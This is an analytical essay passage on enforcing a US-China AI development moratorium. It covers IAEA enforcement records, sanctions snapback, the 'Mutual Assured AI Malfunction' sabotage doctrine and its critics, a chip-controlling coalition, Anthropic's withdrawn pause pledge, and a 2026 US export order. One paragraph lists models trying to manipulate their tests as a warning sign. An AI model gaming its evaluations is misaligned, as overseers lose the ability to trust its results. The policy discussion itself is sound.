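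Famous failures are a biased sample, because a country that keeps a treaty produces no crisis and little is written about it. The IAEA's board has formally found six countries in breach of their inspection agreements (Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria), or about 3 per cent of the NPT's roughly 185 non-nuclear members. Quiet enforcement also gets little attention. In 1988 a Taiwanese nuclear official working for the CIA fled with evidence of secret weapons work, and within months the United States, on which Taiwan relied for its defence, made Taiwan shut down the reactor involved.

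The figure of 3 per cent is too favourable, though, because it leaves out undetected violations and most NPT members never had a weapons programme to give up. The United States and China, by contrast, both have large AI programmes that a moratorium would stop. Their position is closer to that of the superpowers, which succeeded in cutting their missiles when each side could watch the other and still had enough weapons left to feel safe.

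### Restarting, cutting off chips and imposing sanctions

If inspectors caught one party to a moratorium training a forbidden model, the others could restart their own programmes without anyone's permission. In Gan's model, this threat deters cheating. But carrying it out would end the agreement and bring back the race the parties wanted to avoid, and it would work only within the shrinking response window. A milder response would be for governments to let their own companies do only as much extra training as the violator had done, much as the United States revoked visas in response to suspended inspections. Governments would then have to agree on how much training the violator had done, and the extra training would be harder to reverse than a visa revocation.

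In Persuasion, Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, proposed export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation. An embargo on new chips would only gradually slow a violator that already had plenty. At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s could finish a training run as large as the biggest of 2025 in about five months. Cloud companies could close an account the same day, but this would only hurt a violator that rented its computing abroad.

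General trade sanctions have been slower still. The UN first imposed sanctions on Iran four years after its nuclear programme was exposed, and the deal took another nine years. This is far longer than the response window in Gan's main example.

The United States and China could use their Security Council vetoes to protect other violators as well as themselves. The Iran deal had a way around this. If a party complained of serious non-compliance, sanctions would return unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted, and a single permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the following month. An AI treaty could copy the mechanism, so that penalties began automatically and governments friendly to the violator could not block them. Those governments could still refuse to carry out the penalties,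 however. Russia and China declared the return of the Iranian sanctions invalid.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Military strikes and sabotage can be faster than sanctions, but their record is mixed. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor that the IAEA was inspecting. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who studied Iraqi sources, concluded that the attack turned a hesitant nuclear weapons effort into a determined, secret one. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria did not rebuild it. A computer virus usually attributed to the United States and Israel wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them.

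Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (a former Google chief executive) and Alexandr Wang (an AI entrepreneur) put sabotage at the centre of their *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Like Katzke and Futerman, they think rivals might attack a superintelligence project before it was finished. The rivals could hack into its networks and corrupt a training run, and if that failed, they could attack the data centres or the power plants that supply them. Since each side knows the other can do this, neither should expect an all-out bid for superintelligence to work. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and think the great powers are already in it.

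"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes making mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) more stable by having governments spell out how their responses would escalate, from spying to covert cyberattacks and then to physical strikes. It also recommends building data centres far from cities, and enough transparency that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial project by mistake. If the paper is right, a moratorium between the United States and China would not need a court or a vote, because each side could stop the other's violation itself.

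One reply is that an attack might start a war. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, so it can wait until it is sure it has been attacked. Under MAIM, it has to strike first, at a project that may not have harmed anyone yet. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation criticised the analogy in 2025, partly for this reason. They also doubted that a state could count on stopping a rival's project, since the rival could disperse or protect it.

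The simple race game roughly illustrates how the risk of war affects the threat. A state that holds back while its rival races gets −23.5 when the risk of catastrophe is 15 per cent. Suppose it could reliably end the rival's project and restore mutual restraint, but with a 10 per cent chance of starting a war that counts as −100. The expected loss from an attack is then 10, so attacking is worthwhile if the state is at least 43 per cent sure that the rival is racing. If the chance of war is 20 per cent, it must be 85 per cent sure. A lower risk of war therefore makes the threat more believable, but also makes an attack on a false alarm more likely.

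The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that MAIM has an "observability problem". Intelligence agencies could miss a sudden advance in methods or mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one, and it is hard to say what sign should trigger an attack. Satellites can see a building full of chips, but a very capable model might become a decisive one inside it without any outward change. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answered that deterrence has always had to work despite some ambiguity, and that a serious bid for superintelligence would need computing on a scale that is hard to hide. Their second point is persuasive for today's largest training runs, but it would weaken as training became more efficient.

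The most sensible response to Arnold's problem is to agree in advance on warning signs that appear earlier. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests several, including a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, growing attempts by models to manipulate their tests, and unusual increases in computing. Once a sign appeared, specified kinds of development would slow or stop. She accepts that verification can't be perfect and aims to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that complying is rational. But most of her signs would appear inside companies, so a rival government could see them only with access that each side is reluctant to give.

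### A coalition that controls the chips

MIRI argues that a moratorium could work before every country had joined if its members controlled the supply of advanced chips. Members would withhold chips and chipmaking equipment, as in the draft, and also ban imports of AI services developed outside the coalition. They would forbid their citizens to fund, teach or otherwise help a banned project anywhere. Countries that joined could use the members' supervised computing for approved purposes, and poorer ones would get technical help. If an outsider still moved towards superintelligence, members would go from sanctions to cyber operations and finally to seizing or disabling its hardware.

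This should work against most countries. Few have many advanced chips, none could replace the supply chain quickly, and the chips they do have will wear out. The post also describes drawbacks. Members would have to watch every outsider, including harmless ones, and this would weigh most on small countries. Researchers might move to where their work was legal, and members might be tempted to place secret projects abroad. If one outsider got far enough ahead, some members might abandon the agreement and race.

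However, the plan assumes that both the United States and China join. If China broke the agreement, the other members would have relatively little left to withhold, because the United States and its allies already deny China the best chips and lithography machines. The other members could pursue smugglers harder and close Chinese accounts with foreign cloud companies. But Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million advanced chips to China. If those chips were as fast as H100s and all worked on a single training run, they could do as much computation as the largest runs of 2025 in about two weeks.

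The United States would be even harder to coerce. American companies own much of the world's computing capacity and design most of its AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands could in principle stop supplying American companies, but Taiwan and the Netherlands depend on the United States for their defence, and ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego. Most of the pressure would have to come from China, which could restrict rare-earth exports, as it did in 2025, restart its own AI programme, or threaten sabotage.

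MIRI's terms also require a member that withdraws to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters. A small country might do this under pressure, but a superpower that was leaving in order to race would have no reason to, and the remaining members would again have to rely on the threats just described. A chip coalition could therefore help the United States and China enforce a moratorium on everyone else, but it could do little to make either of them comply.

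### Company pledges and a government order

AI companies have already made promises to hold back, and one was dropped for a reason that resembles the treaty problem on a small scale. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it would pause development if its models reached certain capability levels before it had adequate safeguards. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. An executive told TIME that unilateral promises made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

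In its explanation, Anthropic (2026) said that some of the safeguards it had promised for more capable models might be impossible without collective action. For instance, it would probably need help from national security agencies to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model's weights. The company also found its thresholds much vaguer than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong claim that they were safe, but the results did not prove that they were dangerous. By the time slower studies had finished, more powerful models were available.

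The pledge had always had an escape clause, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. By the second version of the policy, the clause allowed Anthropic to weaken its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They also report the company's argument that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive duties. A government under a treaty with similar thresholds would have the same reason not to declare a crossing.

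Williams and Freund are fairly sympathetic to the change. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised regular public reports on risk, and Williams and Freund think honesty is better than a promise the company would not have kept. But they also note that a real pause would have been a believable warning to everyone else, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. The episode fits the trust dilemma well, because Anthropic now says it will adopt stronger measures if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. But a company that sets its own rules can also blame its rivals for a change that suits it commercially.

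On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a non-binding White House accord. Each agreed to have internal controls on its models, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a supervising committee of the board. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it names no common auditor or single method of testing, so each company can choose who examines it and how.

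A former negotiator for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which can impose conditions on foreign investments, examined the accord's wording in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the controls, and a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody could ever show that a company had broken such a promise. The companies use "will" only when they commit to holding regular meetings. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the accord allows that the steps might later become law. None of these steps would limit how large a model the companies could train.

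On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5.21 pm and the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

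Anthropic complied with the US export controls even though it disagreed with them. It understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but said the demonstration it had seen revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. These were the first export controls the US is known to have used against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 after only a request from the government, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

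So a government can act very quickly against a company under its jurisdiction. Anthropic's staff, offices and contracts were subject to American law, and the company had no veto. If Washington and Beijing both wanted a moratorium, each could probably make its leading companies stop serving or training a model within days, though it would still have to check that they had obeyed. The June order only cut off customers and did not require Anthropic to stop training or delete anything.

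The order was also meant to keep a powerful model out of foreign hands, which is nearly the opposite of what a moratorium would require. And the US government could reverse the order as easily as it had imposed it. Officials restored access to Mythos 5 for some trusted American organisations after two weeks, and lifted the controls altogether on 30 June. Under a moratorium, the Chinese government would have to rely on orders like this one, which the US government could cancel without consulting China.
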